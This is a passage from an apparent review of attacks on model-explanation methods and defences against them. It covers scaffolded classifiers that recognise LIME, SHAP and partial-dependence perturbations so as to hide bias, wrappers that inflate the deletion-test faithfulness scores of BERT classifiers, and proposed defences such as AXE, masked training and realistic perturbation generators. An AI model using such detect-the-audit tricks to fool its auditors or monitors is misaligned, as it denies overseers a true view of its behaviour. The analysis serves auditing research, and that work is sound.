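### Guessing the auditor's method

Slack and colleagues found that classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A detector trained on LIME's copies can rely on values that no record contains, but SHAP's mixtures contain no such values unless the background record is itself an average.

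The deception works even if the provider does not know the auditor's settings. Changing LIME's distance measure, or its kernel width from 0.15√d to 0.95√d, where d is the number of features, made no difference. This is expected, since these settings only change how much each perturbed copy counts, and the innocuous rule supplies the output for nearly all of the copies. For SHAP, a background set of 5 or 15 cluster centres worked as well for the provider as the 10 used in training. A background of all zeros made the deception more effective, presumably because a record full of zeros is unlike any real person's and so is easy to detect. An auditor therefore gains little from adjusting one explainer's settings, and more from adding a second explainer that the provider did not plan for.

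In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to build that advantage into a single method. They first repeated the COMPAS experiments, mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results, with thresholds of about 0.75 for LIME and 0.5 for SHAP. This confirms that the published code produces the published results, but it is weaker evidence that the deception works when others implement it or on other data.

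The paper's combined explainer multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, in the hope that one method would still be reliable when the other had failed. Its "explanation accuracy" stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's.

The test was easy, however, because Chauhan and colleagues used detectors trained against LIME or SHAP and never built one against the combination. They acknowledge this and leave it to future work. If the provider has fooled LIME completely but not SHAP, LIME gives race a value near zero and the made-up column a large one, while SHAP does the opposite. Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values then gives a product close to zero for both features, and the small amounts that remain decide the ranking. If the provider has fooled both methods, the made-up column has two large values and easily ranks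 above race.

Multiplying the two explanations also destroys information that an auditor needs. Chauhan and colleagues justify it by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and the product of two negative values is positive. A feature that lowered the applicant's score according to both methods would appear to have raised it. Reading the explanations side by side would keep the signs and show the disagreement between them, which should make an auditor suspicious.

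### Trained models and partial dependence plots

Rules that decide on race alone make an experiment easy to interpret, but they are poor imitations of the models that banks and courts buy. A discriminatory credit model would more likely use income, savings and repayment history, and also give gender or race a modest weight. In some ways that bias would be easier to hide. The biased and innocuous rules would agree about most applicants, so the detector's mistakes would reduce fidelity less, and any bias that still showed in the explanation would be a fraction of an already small attribution. But race might not rank first even in an accurate explanation of such a model, so Slack and colleagues' measure could not show whether the scaffolding had worked.

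The made-up columns are another weakness, because an auditor who learned that a bail decision rested entirely on an unfamiliar yes-or-no column would ask what the column recorded. The innocuous rule for German Credit used an existing column, so that result is more worrying than the perfect scores on the other two datasets, even though it comes from only 100 applicants.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, replaced the simple biased rule with trained models, and attacked a different tool. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To find the height of the curve at age 20, one sets the age in every record to 20, leaves the other columns alone, runs all the altered records through the model and averages the outputs. With n records, and x₋ⱼ for everything in a record except feature j, the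 curve at the value v is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ m(v, x₋ⱼ)

American insurance regulators use such plots. According to Xin and colleagues, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects, in a white paper, that insurers that price with tree-based models will supply plots of how each variable relates to the prediction.

The plots share SHAP's weakness. Setting every driver's age to 20 creates what Huang and Hooker, in *When AI Transparency Backfires*, describe as a young age paired with decades of driving history. A detector can recognise these drivers, but the provider wants more than an innocuous answer for them. Some altered records will slip past the detector and get the biased output, so the answers to the rest have to overcompensate. If the detector catches a share λ of the altered records at the value v, and the original model's average output on the others is ρ, then the answer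 that brings the curve to a chosen target is

γ = [target − (1 − λ) · ρ] / λ

A hypothetical insurer wants the plot to show 0.10 claims a year at every age. At age 20, the detector catches half the altered records, and the original model predicts an average of 0.16 claims for the other half. The caught records must then get an average of (0.10 − 0.08) / 0.5 = 0.04. If the detector caught only a quarter of them, those records would have to get (0.10 − 0.12) / 0.25 = −0.08, an impossible number of claims. Xin and colleagues list such outputs among the limits of their method, and an auditor who looked at individual outputs might notice them.

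The method was tested on a boosted-tree model that predicted claims from 14 features in 99,918 French motor insurance records, and on a neural network trained on about 5,800 COMPAS defendants. In each case it nearly flattened the plotted curves for two features at the same time. These were the driver's age and the vehicle's value in the insurance data, and age and race in COMPAS.

As with SHAP, the deception changes some of the original model's predictions for real people. A more sensitive detector flags more altered records and generally makes the curve flatter, but it also replaces more of those predictions. According to the abstract, the method retains "almost all" of them. The clearest figure comes from a simulation with six features and pairwise correlations of only 0.3, where the manipulated model kept 92.09% of the original predictions. In that simulation, Xin and colleagues flattened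 the curve of a feature that mattered and produced a steep curve for one that had no effect.

The simulation shows that many weak relations between columns are enough to detect perturbed inputs. A detector does not need a strong, obvious relation, such as the correlation of 0.92 between a driver's age and the age of their licence. However, the manipulated curves in the simulation had a visible bend where the detection was unreliable.

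Xin and colleagues' detector differed from Slack and colleagues' in its training data. They generated artificial records by drawing each column independently from the values that occur in the data, instead of using the plot's own altered records, so the detector could learn only which combinations were unusual. They suspect that LIME was so easy to fool partly because its noise produces impossible single values, like an age with decimals, which their artificial records did not contain. A detector of this kind might carry over from one explainer to another better than one trained on LIME's noise, which would help when the auditor's method has to be guessed, but they did not test theirs against LIME or SHAP.

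A partial dependence curve is the average of individual curves, one for each record, and the manipulation that flattens the average leaves odd jumps in some of them. Xin and colleagues found that plotting every individual curve for age in COMPAS exposed these jumps. Plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less, and they think a more careful attacker could smooth the jumps.

### Larger tables and neural networks

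Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, applied scaffolding to larger datasets. They used four tables from computer security, on phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent shopping sites, the largest with 235,795 records. For each table they trained a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model and two neural networks, and scaffolded all of them. The features they tried to hide, such as whether a website uses HTTPS, are unrelated to race or gender, but the mechanism is the same.

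They also trained a single detector on both LIME's and SHAP's perturbations. Such a detector removes most of the advantage an auditor gets from the poor transfer between the two methods, and is close to the one Chauhan and colleagues needed to test their combination fairly. Mia and Pritom report that the scaffolding worked for every dataset and model, even though they had dropped strongly correlated columns beforehand, which should have made perturbed inputs harder to recognise.

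The detailed results cover only one of the 16 combinations, a neural network on the shopping sites, which is the smallest table, with 1,140 records. Before scaffolding, LIME always ranked the hidden feature third in the biased model. Afterward, the feature was no longer among the top five. SHAP had ranked it first for more than 60% of the records, and scaffolding moved it down. Hiding a feature that starts in third place is a more realistic test than hiding one that alone determines the model's output.

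These results do not show how much of the biased behaviour survived. Mia and Pritom measured accuracy, and the scaffolded models were about as accurate as the biased ones. But a model can stop using the protected feature and keep its accuracy if the other columns predict the outcome nearly as well. On the intrusion data, the detector flagged 256 of the test records, a little under a tenth, and these got the innocuous model's answer. Mia and Pritom expect the deception to improve as that share rises, but it would improve only because the model would be discriminating against fewer people. Slack and colleagues reported fidelity, but Mia and Pritom did not. That measure would have shown whether the model had hidden its bias or become fairer.

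Neural networks can also be manipulated without a detector. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) describes how to adjust a network so that its final decisions stay the same while the probabilities behind them shift. LIME usually fits its formula to the probabilities, so the features that drive the decision can disappear from the explanation. When Mia and Pritom repeated this on the intrusion data, the feature was only partly hidden, falling from first place to third as its average LIME score dropped from 0.35 to 0.14. The network's F1 score for detecting intrusions also fell, from about 82% to 77%.

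Small tables are common in this research. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, drove SHAP's value for gender to about zero by swapping scores between people after the model had produced them, but their two datasets contain 520 patients and 1,000 loan applicants. Even the larger studies use tables with at most a few dozen columns, and Mia and Pritom say theirs does not cover deep models or very large datasets. The evidence against LIME and SHAP is therefore strongest for the kind of tabular data that lenders, insurers and courts keep. These experiments give no success rate for models that read text or images.

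## Why deletion tests can be fooled in the same way

A deletion test compares a model's output on a real input with its output on a changed one. If the model can recognise the changed input, its provider can choose the second output, and so largely choose the score.

A provider might fool a deletion test to hide bias, since an auditor who distrusts an innocuous explanation may use the test to check it. A provider with no bias to hide might also want its explanations to look more faithful than they are, for instance to do well on a benchmark. Researchers have studied score inflation in text models, and hidden bias with the scaffolded classifiers that Slack and colleagues built for tabular data.

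### Inflating a faithfulness score

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a wrapper, a program around an existing text classifier that controls how each input is handled. Its detector distinguishes whole texts, texts that contain only the words of an explanation, and texts with those words removed. For the two kinds of altered text, it must also identify which class the explanation supported. Film reviews are positive or negative, so the detector has five possible outputs for them.

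The wrapper passes whole texts to the original classifier and returns the usual prediction and explanation. For a positive review, it outputs 100% confidence that the review is positive when given only the explanation, and 0% when given the review with the explanation removed.

In the paper's example, the classifier is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident after the words highlighted by the explanation are removed. Comprehensiveness is this drop in confidence, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper lowers the confidence after removal to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, although neither the highlighted words nor the prediction for the full review changes.

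The experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model, for both the classifier and the detector. The explanation was the top-ranked 10% of the words. The table gives the results on film reviews for four ways of ranking the words: by attention (weights that the network computes internally), by integrated gradients (a method based on the model's slopes), by LIME, and at random. The sufficiency scores are signed so that higher is better.

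| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score on whole reviews was 92.4 with and without the wrapper. On two of the other four datasets, the wrapper lowered the score by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector mistook some whole texts for altered ones.

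The random ranking is the most telling case. It involves no contact with the classifier, so it can't reflect how the classifier works, but with the wrapper it scored far higher than any of the honest methods did without one. (The published table gives identical random scores for film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so one row may be a copying error. On the three remaining datasets, wrapped random explanations scored between 0.65 and 0.91, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that row.)

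Sufficiency rose much less than comprehensiveness because it had less room to rise. The original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it had only the explanation's words, and still 77.7% confident without them, so the wrapper could lower the second figure much further than it could raise the first. The detector also misjudged some of the texts that contained only an explanation, as the sufficiency score of −0.09 for attention shows. With a perfect detector, confidence on those texts would be 100%, so the score could never be negative.

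There is also a limit on the two scores together. Writing m(x) for the confidence on the whole text and r for the explanation's words, as before, but with the sign of sufficiency reversed, their sum is

[m(x) − m(x without r)] + [m(r alone) − m(x)] = m(r alone) − m(x without r)

The confidence on the whole text cancels out, leaving the difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. In the example above, where m(x) is 0.7, the wrapper can reach at most 0.7 on comprehensiveness and 0.3 on sufficiency. If the classifier were more confident about the whole text, the limit on comprehensiveness would be higher and the limit on sufficiency would be lower by the same amount.

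Both terms left in the sum are outputs on altered texts, so a provider who controls those outputs controls the sum. On film reviews, the wrapper raised the average sum from 0.14 to 0.78. On BoolQ with LIME, where the detector was 99.8% accurate, the sum reached 1.00. A sum near 1 doesn't prove cheating, since an honest classifier that used only the highlighted words could also reach it. But a provider can get the same score with randomly chosen highlighted words.

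The person running the test can also manipulate the score, even when the model isn't designed to detect deletions. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three explanation methods on images of handwritten digits, using a score for which lower is better. When they replaced the deleted pixels with random noise, a simple gradient method scored best, at 20.23, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, scored worst, at 25.19. When they blurred the pixels instead, layer-wise relevance propagation scored best, at 19.31. Both replacements are common. They propose ranking methods across many settings, so that a tester can't pick a favourable one. That would not help against a model that recognises deletions under every setting.

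### Scoring false explanations of a scaffolded classifier

The wrapper changes only the scores of explanations, not the explanations themselves. In a bias audit, the concern is that a deletion test will support a false explanation from LIME or SHAP.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, tested this with ten scaffolded classifiers built by Slack and colleagues' method. The classifiers used race or gender on real records, so a true explanation ranks that feature first. The researchers wrote true explanations by hand, along with false ones that ranked an innocuous feature first. They scored both kinds with PGI, which adds noise to the top-ranked feature; PGU, which adds noise to all the others; and AXE, their own method, which uses only real records. They report the same results in their 2026 paper.

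The table gives the score of the true explanation, then the score of the best-scoring false one. Higher is better for PGI and AXE, and lower is better for PGU.

| Dataset | Built to fool | Innocuous features | PGI: true / false | PGU: true / false | AXE: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | LIME | 1 | 0.032 / 0.148 | 0.486 / 0.536 | 1.000 / 0.680 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 1 | 0.037 / 0 | 0.475 / 0.529 | 0.990 / 0.690 |
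| COMPAS | LIME | 1 | 0.006 / 0 | 0.481 / 0.479 | 0.992 / 0.739 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 1 | 0.006 / 0.035 | 0.091 / 0.077 | 0.968 / 0.761 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 2 | 0.006 / 0.001 | 0.520 / 0.520 | 0.990 / 0.739 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 2 | 0.005 / 0.041 | 0.104 / 0.090 | 0.956 / 0.746 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 1 | 0.103 / 0 | 0.479 / 0.460 | 1.000 / 0.765 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 1 | 0.089 / 0.006 | 0.446 / 0.429 | 0.985 / 0.765 |
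| Communities and Crime | LIME | 2 | 0.101 / 0.001 | 0.534 / 0.536 | 0.995 / 0.760 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 2 | 0.094 / 0.006 | 0.479 / 0.470 | 0.955 / 0.760 |

Rawal and colleagues report that PGI failed to put the true explanation first for 3 of the 10 classifiers, PGU failed for 7, and AXE never failed. The table matches these counts, though only six of the PGU failures gave a false explanation the better score, and the seventh is a tie at 0.520. Some of the other PGU margins are only a few thousandths, so they could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated.

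In another respect, the count makes the deletion tests look better than they are, because it leaves out explanations that named a feature neither rule used. The researchers scored these too, and on all four COMPAS classifiers they got a higher PGI score than the true explanation, in one case 0.067 against 0.006. If a test passes only when the true explanation beats every alternative, PGI passes for 4 of the 10 classifiers, PGU for 2 and AXE for all 10.

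How a scaffolded classifier is built probably explains most of these failures. For a hypothetical defendant on whom the biased rule returns yes and the innocuous rule returns no, the classifier returns yes on the real record. Adding noise to every column except race makes the detector flag the record, so the output becomes no. Adding noise to every column except the innocuous one has the same effect. PGU is therefore the same whichever feature the explanation names. For a defendant on whom the rules agree, the output doesn't change in either case.

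If the rules disagree about half the time, PGU should be near 0.5 for every explanation. For the classifiers built to fool LIME, it was between 0.43 and 0.54 whichever feature the tester held fixed. PGU was measuring how often the two rules disagree, so testers can't use it to find out which rule the classifier applies to real people.

PGI has a related problem. A little noise in a yes-or-no column seldom changes either rule's output, but it can make the detector switch rules, so the score depends on how sensitive the detector is to noise in that column. PGI did best on Communities and Crime, probably because the protected feature there is a percentage. Noise can push a town across the biased rule's threshold and change that rule's output without the detector switching rules.

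The German Credit classifier built to fool LIME is the worst case for an auditor. LIME wrongly identifies the loan rate as the main reason for most decisions, and PGI scores this false explanation higher (0.148) than the true one (0.032). Both methods rely on the classifier's outputs on noisy records, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The provider didn't have to plan for PGI, since the classifier's detector had learned to recognise only LIME's perturbations.

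A deletion test therefore can't independently confirm an attribution when both rely on perturbed inputs, though it can still contradict one. On the COMPAS classifiers built to fool LIME, PGI scored the false explanations near zero, which would be a reason to doubt LIME. But an auditor couldn't safely trust the top-scoring feature instead, because on these classifiers PGI gave higher scores to features that neither rule used.

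Rawal and colleagues also show why a deletion test can be made to match LIME or SHAP exactly. Suppose a test scores an attribution by how well it predicts the model's outputs on altered copies of x. For a copy z, the attribution I predicts m(x) + I · (z − x), and the test measures how far this is from m(z). An explainer that picks the I with the smallest error will score best by construction. Depending on how the copies are made and weighted, that explainer is essentially LIME, SHAP or the gradient.

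They conclude that PGI is nearly interchangeable with LIME. This is too strong, because PGI uses only the ranking of the features and doesn't compare the sizes of the attributions with the changes in output. PGI also contradicted LIME's false explanation on some classifiers.

### AXE, a score that uses only real records

AXE (short for ground-truth agnostic explanation evaluation) asks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict what the model does. The auditor needs a set of real records, the model's output for each of them and an explanation for each. For one applicant, AXE works as follows:

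1. Take the n features that the applicant's explanation ranks highest, and ignore all the other columns.
2. Find the k records that are closest to the applicant's on those n features.
3. Predict the model's output for the applicant by a majority vote of its outputs on those k records.
4. Check whether the prediction matches the model's actual output.

The score is the share of applicants for whom the prediction from their neighbours matches the model's output. Each applicant's neighbours depend on that applicant's explanation, so AXE scores individual explanations instead of a single ranking for the whole model. To avoid choosing one n, the auditor can repeat the procedure for every n and average the results. The model never receives an altered record, so there are no perturbed inputs for its detector to identify.

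Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with 20,000 points in four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs yes when the first coordinate is positive, whatever the second is. To score an explanation that names the first coordinate, AXE compares the point (2, 2) with others whose first coordinate is near 2. The model outputs yes for nearly all of them, so AXE predicts its output at (2, 2) correctly and the score is close to 1. If the explanation names the second coordinate, the neighbours come from both upper clusters. The model outputs yes for half of them, so the score is about 0.5.

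PGI works poorly on the same example, even though the model isn't designed to hide bias. Small noise leaves the point on the same side of the decision boundary, so both explanations score zero. PGI can distinguish them only when the noise is so large that many of the noisy points lie where there are no real data.

AXE's weakness is that it measures how well features predict a model's outputs, and a feature can predict them without the model using it. Suppose a lender decides by race alone, and a yes-or-no column for living in a certain district matches race for 95% of applicants of each race. An explanation that names race scores 1.00, and one that names the district scores about 0.95. For a lender that decides by district alone, the scores are reversed. If the district column matched race perfectly, both explanations would score 1.00 for both lenders, and AXE could not distinguish the lenders.

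The ten scaffolded classifiers were an easy test. Each biased rule used a single feature, which predicted the outputs almost perfectly, and on COMPAS and Communities and Crime the false explanations named made-up columns unrelated to race. A careful provider would choose an innocuous rule based on a real column closely correlated with the protected feature, which would make the gap between the scores much smaller. A model that gave race a modest weight among many other features would also be a harder test, since race alone might predict its outputs no better than income does.

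An auditor should also compare an explanation's AXE score with those of rival explanations and not read much into the score by itself. On COMPAS, the made-up column scored about 0.74. About half the defendants are black, so a column unrelated to race should predict the outputs correctly only about half the time, and something other than correlation must have raised the score. The published algorithm doesn't exclude a record from its own neighbours, which may have contributed.

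AXE also scores only the explanations it is given. If the scaffolding works, LIME and SHAP will not produce the true explanation, so the auditor has to add one that names the protected feature, as the researchers did.

Members of the same group have since turned this idea into an explanation method that needs no altered inputs. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, fit one formula to a model's existing inputs and outputs:

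m(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

Here G is the best guess when nothing is known about a person, fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much learning feature j's value should shift that guess, and F converts the total to a probability when the model is a classifier. The shifts fⱼ(xⱼ) are used as the attribution. During fitting, the method leaves out random sets of features so that the formula gives a reasonable estimate from the remaining ones. The method needs no extra queries, whereas SHAP by default needs 500 to explain one prediction.

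Rawal and colleagues call the method "invulnerable" to attacks like scaffolding, which is fair for any attack that works by changing the answers to altered inputs. But they define importance as predictiveness and make no causal assumptions, so the district in the lending example would get a large attribution even if the lender never used it. The method can also disagree with SHAP about an honest model. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, an age of 30 lowered the predicted risk according to this method and raised it according to SHAP. Both can be right, because the method measures what the patient's age suggests about the prediction, while SHAP measures how the prediction changes when age changes and other values stay fixed.

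### Training models on masked inputs

Another response is to keep deletion tests but train the models on texts with missing words. Those texts then resemble the training data, so a model's outputs on them should reflect what it has learned.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) propose this for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Their example is a model that has learned to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with a mask, a marker that stands for a missing word. The model's training data contained no masks, so its output for the mask depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. The explanation compares the real prediction with that arbitrary output.

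Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a masked copy of every text during training. The copy keeps the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The label may no longer fit if the missing words decided it, as when a negative review loses the word "terrible", but they argue that a good model will learn to give a suitably uncertain answer based on the words that remain.

Across six datasets, accuracy on whole texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on masked texts improved by as much as 22.9 points. The method of removing words had made a difference of more than 10 points in some cases, and that difference almost disappeared.

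Training on masked texts also lowered the deletion scores. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words and kept the one with the highest comprehensiveness, which was 0.56 for an ordinary model and 0.32 for one trained this way. They think it is easier to find deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme when the resulting texts are unfamiliar to the model. If so, much of an ordinary model's high score comes from its erratic behaviour on strange inputs, even when nobody has tried to inflate the score.

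Training still doesn't match testing exactly, because the training masks are random, while an explanation removes particular words. Training on the deletions that explanations make could require up to a thousand times as many runs of the model, and a few limited attempts did not work well.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed the idea further. They masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch and left the other half whole. They also added a statistical check for masked texts unlike those the model was trained to handle. It compares the model's internal activations on a test text with those on masked validation texts and flags the text if its activations look unusual. They applied the method to 16 datasets, and explanation methods that mask words became consistently more faithful.

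The provider has to train the model on masked data before any audit begins, because an auditor can't add masked training to a finished model from outside. An auditor could retrain a copy on masked data, but the copy would be a different model and might not share the original's bias.

A provider can also game a separate evaluator. EVAL-X learns from randomly masked texts with their true labels, then predicts a text's label from only the words in an explanation. It is meant to expose systems whose explanations merely encode the answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a simple way to pass this test. The system makes its prediction, then highlights the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted class. Given ten such words, EVAL-X labelled 83.7% of film reviews correctly, close enough to the classifier's own 92.5% to avoid suspicion. Given a hundred,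 it reached 92.4%. The system chose the words using only the predicted label and word counts, so they revealed nothing about how the classifier had reached its prediction.

Masked training therefore works best when the provider wants its explanations to be accurate. It makes masked texts familiar to the model, but they still look different from whole ones, so a dishonest provider could train a model exactly as Hase and colleagues recommend and then add a wrapper that recognises the masks. It could also train the model itself to switch, by labelling the masked copies according to an innocuous rule. In a black-box audit, the auditor would have only the provider's word for how the model was trained.

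Madsen and colleagues' statistical check would not rule out this deception either. It requires the model's internal activations, which a black-box auditor doesn't have. Even with those activations, the check only compares masked texts with other masked texts. A model trained to answer every masked text innocuously should produce similar activations for both sets and pass the check.

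## Drawing perturbations that look like real data

A perturbation detector relies on differences between perturbed and real inputs. If an auditor could draw perturbed inputs from the same distribution as real records, the detector would do no better than chance, and a scaffolded classifier could not limit its innocuous answers to the audit.

The provider would then have to choose between hiding the bias and using it. If the perturbed copies and the real records have identical distributions, the detector classifies the same share of each as real. As with any detector that misses copies at random, race loses first place in LIME's ranking only if the detector mistakes fewer than about half of the copies for real records. The provider could therefore hide race from LIME only by applying the biased rule to fewer than about half of its real applicants.

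### Learning to generate realistic records

In practice an auditor has to approximate the distribution from a sample of real records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja do this with a data generator, a model that learns from real records and produces new ones like them. They replace the usual sampling step in LIME and SHAP with the generator and call the results gLIME and gSHAP.

Their most successful generator, TreeEnsemble, is a collection of random decision trees built from the data. To make a new record, it picks a tree at random and follows a path from the root to a leaf, setting the value of each feature the path tests. For example, a path might limit age to under 25 and then previous offences to fewer than two. At the leaf, the generator draws the remaining features independently from the values of the real records that ended there. Independent draws do less harm here than in ordinary SHAP because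 the records in a leaf resemble each other. The generator can also move to another tree to set the remaining features.

They also tried an autoencoder and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The autoencoder is a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a record and the other reconstructs it with some random variation. The RBF network draws records from bell-shaped clusters fitted to the data.

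gLIME uses complete generated records and leaves it to LIME's distance weights to favour those near the applicant. In gSHAP the generator supplies only the background set. SHAP still mixes its records with the applicant's, so a mixture can be unrealistic even when both of its sources are realistic.

Saito, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, draw perturbations with CT-GAN, a generative adversarial network for tables. One network turns random numbers into records, and a second learns to tell those records from real ones. The first is trained to fool the second, which makes its records more realistic. The second network has the same job as a provider's perturbation detector, so the auditor's generator is trained against the kind of model it will need to fool. To explain a decision, Saito and colleagues steer the generator towards the applicant's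 categories, discard the records that the second network scores as unrealistic, and fit LIME's linear formula to the rest.

An auditor needs real records to train any of these generators. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

### When the provider has the generator too

A new sampling method will appear effective against a detector trained on the old one. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja therefore let the provider use the better generators too, and tested nearly every combination of a generator for the explainer and a generator for training the detector. As in Slack and colleagues' experiments, the biased rule used only the protected feature.

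The table shows the share of test records for which each explainer gave the protected feature the largest attribution, so higher is better for the auditor. In every column, the detector was trained on the same kind of samples the explainer uses. The last column is for IME, an older method of estimating Shapley values.

| Dataset | Innocuous features | LIME | gLIME with trees | SHAP | gSHAP with trees | IME |
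|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 0% | 100% | 43% | 20% | 77% |
| COMPAS | 2 | 10% | 100% | 33% | 50% | 94% |
| German Credit | 1 | 0% | 92% | 10% | 0% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 4% | 57% |

The tree generator helped LIME expose the bias on COMPAS and German Credit, even though the provider had the same generator, but it did not reliably help SHAP. Against a detector trained on ordinary SHAP's mixtures, gSHAP ranked race first for 93% of COMPAS defendants. When the detector was trained using the tree generator, that fell to 20%, and gSHAP did worse than ordinary SHAP in four of the five rows. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the mixing causes this, since gLIME uses whole records from the generator.

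The gSHAP figures look less bad for the auditor when we also consider how often the provider could use the biased rule. On COMPAS, the detector trained on the tree generator applied the biased rule to only 43% of real defendants, compared with 80% for the detector trained on ordinary SHAP. The provider hid race from most explanations, but more than half of the defendants got a decision that did not depend on race.

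A cautious provider could go further and apply the biased rule only when the detector is very sure that an input is real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested this on COMPAS by varying the probability that the detector had to reach. These are the results for gLIME with the tree generator, against a detector trained on the same generator:

| Probability required | Real defendants judged by the biased rule | Race ranked first |
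|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 0% |

Race disappears from first place when the biased rule decides about half the real cases, as expected if the detector can hardly tell generated records from real ones. The row for 0.5 repeats the earlier experiment, which gave 100%, so results near this point vary between runs. A provider that discriminated against only a quarter of defendants could still hide it completely from gLIME. With gSHAP, race lost first place more gradually and still ranked first for 8% of defendants at 0.6. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that a few such cases are enough to warn of bias.

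Saito and colleagues also tested both kinds of provider. When the detector was trained on ordinary LIME's records, their version of LIME ranked the protected feature first for 99.9% of cases on COMPAS, 61% on German Credit and 7% on Communities and Crime. When the detector was trained on CT-GAN's records, the figures were 84%, 29% and 6%. Ordinary LIME scored 0% in every test. Their German Credit results are much weaker than gLIME's 92%, but the two teams prepared the data differently, so the choice of generator may not be the only reason.

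Crude sampling is still useful when realistic sampling is available. A detector trained on the autoencoder's realistic records failed to recognise ordinary LIME's noise, and LIME then ranked the protected feature first for at least 98% of records on all three datasets. An auditor who uses both kinds of sampling forces the provider to prepare for both. The provider can train one detector on several kinds of perturbation, as Mia and Pritom did for LIME and SHAP.

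### Why Communities and Crime is harder

gLIME with the tree generator never ranked the white share of the population first on Communities and Crime, even when the detector had trained only on ordinary LIME's noise. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja blame the dataset's strong dependencies. Many of its 100 columns are shares of one total, such as the white share and the Asian share, and these have to add up to 1. A generator might produce a town that is 70% white, 25% black and 15% Asian. Each figure is plausible, but together they make 110%. Generators are unlikely to learn such a rule exactly, while a detector needs only a rough version of it to reject many of the generated towns.

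Saito and colleagues' results suggest that correlations between features may also hide some of the bias. Their filtered version ranked the white share among the top 10 of the 100 features for 84% of places, though seldom first. Ordinary LIME ranked it in the top 10 for 9%, about what a random ranking would achieve. The realistic records therefore revealed much of the bias. But they also preserve correlations, and in a linear fit, columns that rise and fall with the white share can take over part of its coefficient. Neither paper reports how these explainers rank the white share when the biased rule runs without the scaffolding, which would show how much of the failure is due to the scaffolding.

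### IME

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's IME predates SHAP and estimates the same Shapley values by plain sampling. To measure one feature's contribution, it draws a random order of the features and a random record from the training data. It then builds two inputs, both with the applicant's values for features that come before the measured one in the order and the drawn record's values for features that come after it. The measured feature has the applicant's value in the first input and the drawn record's value in the second. The attribution is the model's output on the first input minus its output on the second, averaged over many draws.

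IME resisted the attack well without any generator, except on Communities and Crime with one innocuous feature. Its background data is a more likely cause than its lack of a linear surrogate model, which Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest may explain the result. Kernel SHAP does fit a linear model, but its regression recovers the same Shapley values as IME when both use the same background data. IME fills in missing features with values from real people, while Kernel SHAP in these experiments used cluster centres. The detectors seem to have been worse at recognising IME's mixtures, since the biased rule was applied to 72% of real defendants with the COMPAS detector for IME, compared with 80% with the one for SHAP.

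The drawback is that IME needed many samples for honest models, an average of 8,000 to 45,000 on COMPAS and 33,000 to 144,000 on Communities and Crime, depending on the model. In preliminary tests, the tree generator reduced the number of samples by roughly 30% to 50%.

Changing the sampling can also change the explanation of an honest model. On COMPAS, the tree generator changed LIME's attributions by about 0.1 on average, but SHAP's by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor who switches from LIME to gLIME should therefore expect some differences that aren't caused by deception.

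### Staying close to real records

An auditor can also make perturbed inputs more realistic by changing less. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which favours replacement values close to the applicant's own. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the background records, the output for a coalition S becomes a weighted average:

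v(S) = Σ wᵢ · m(x on S, bᵢ elsewhere) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ²)

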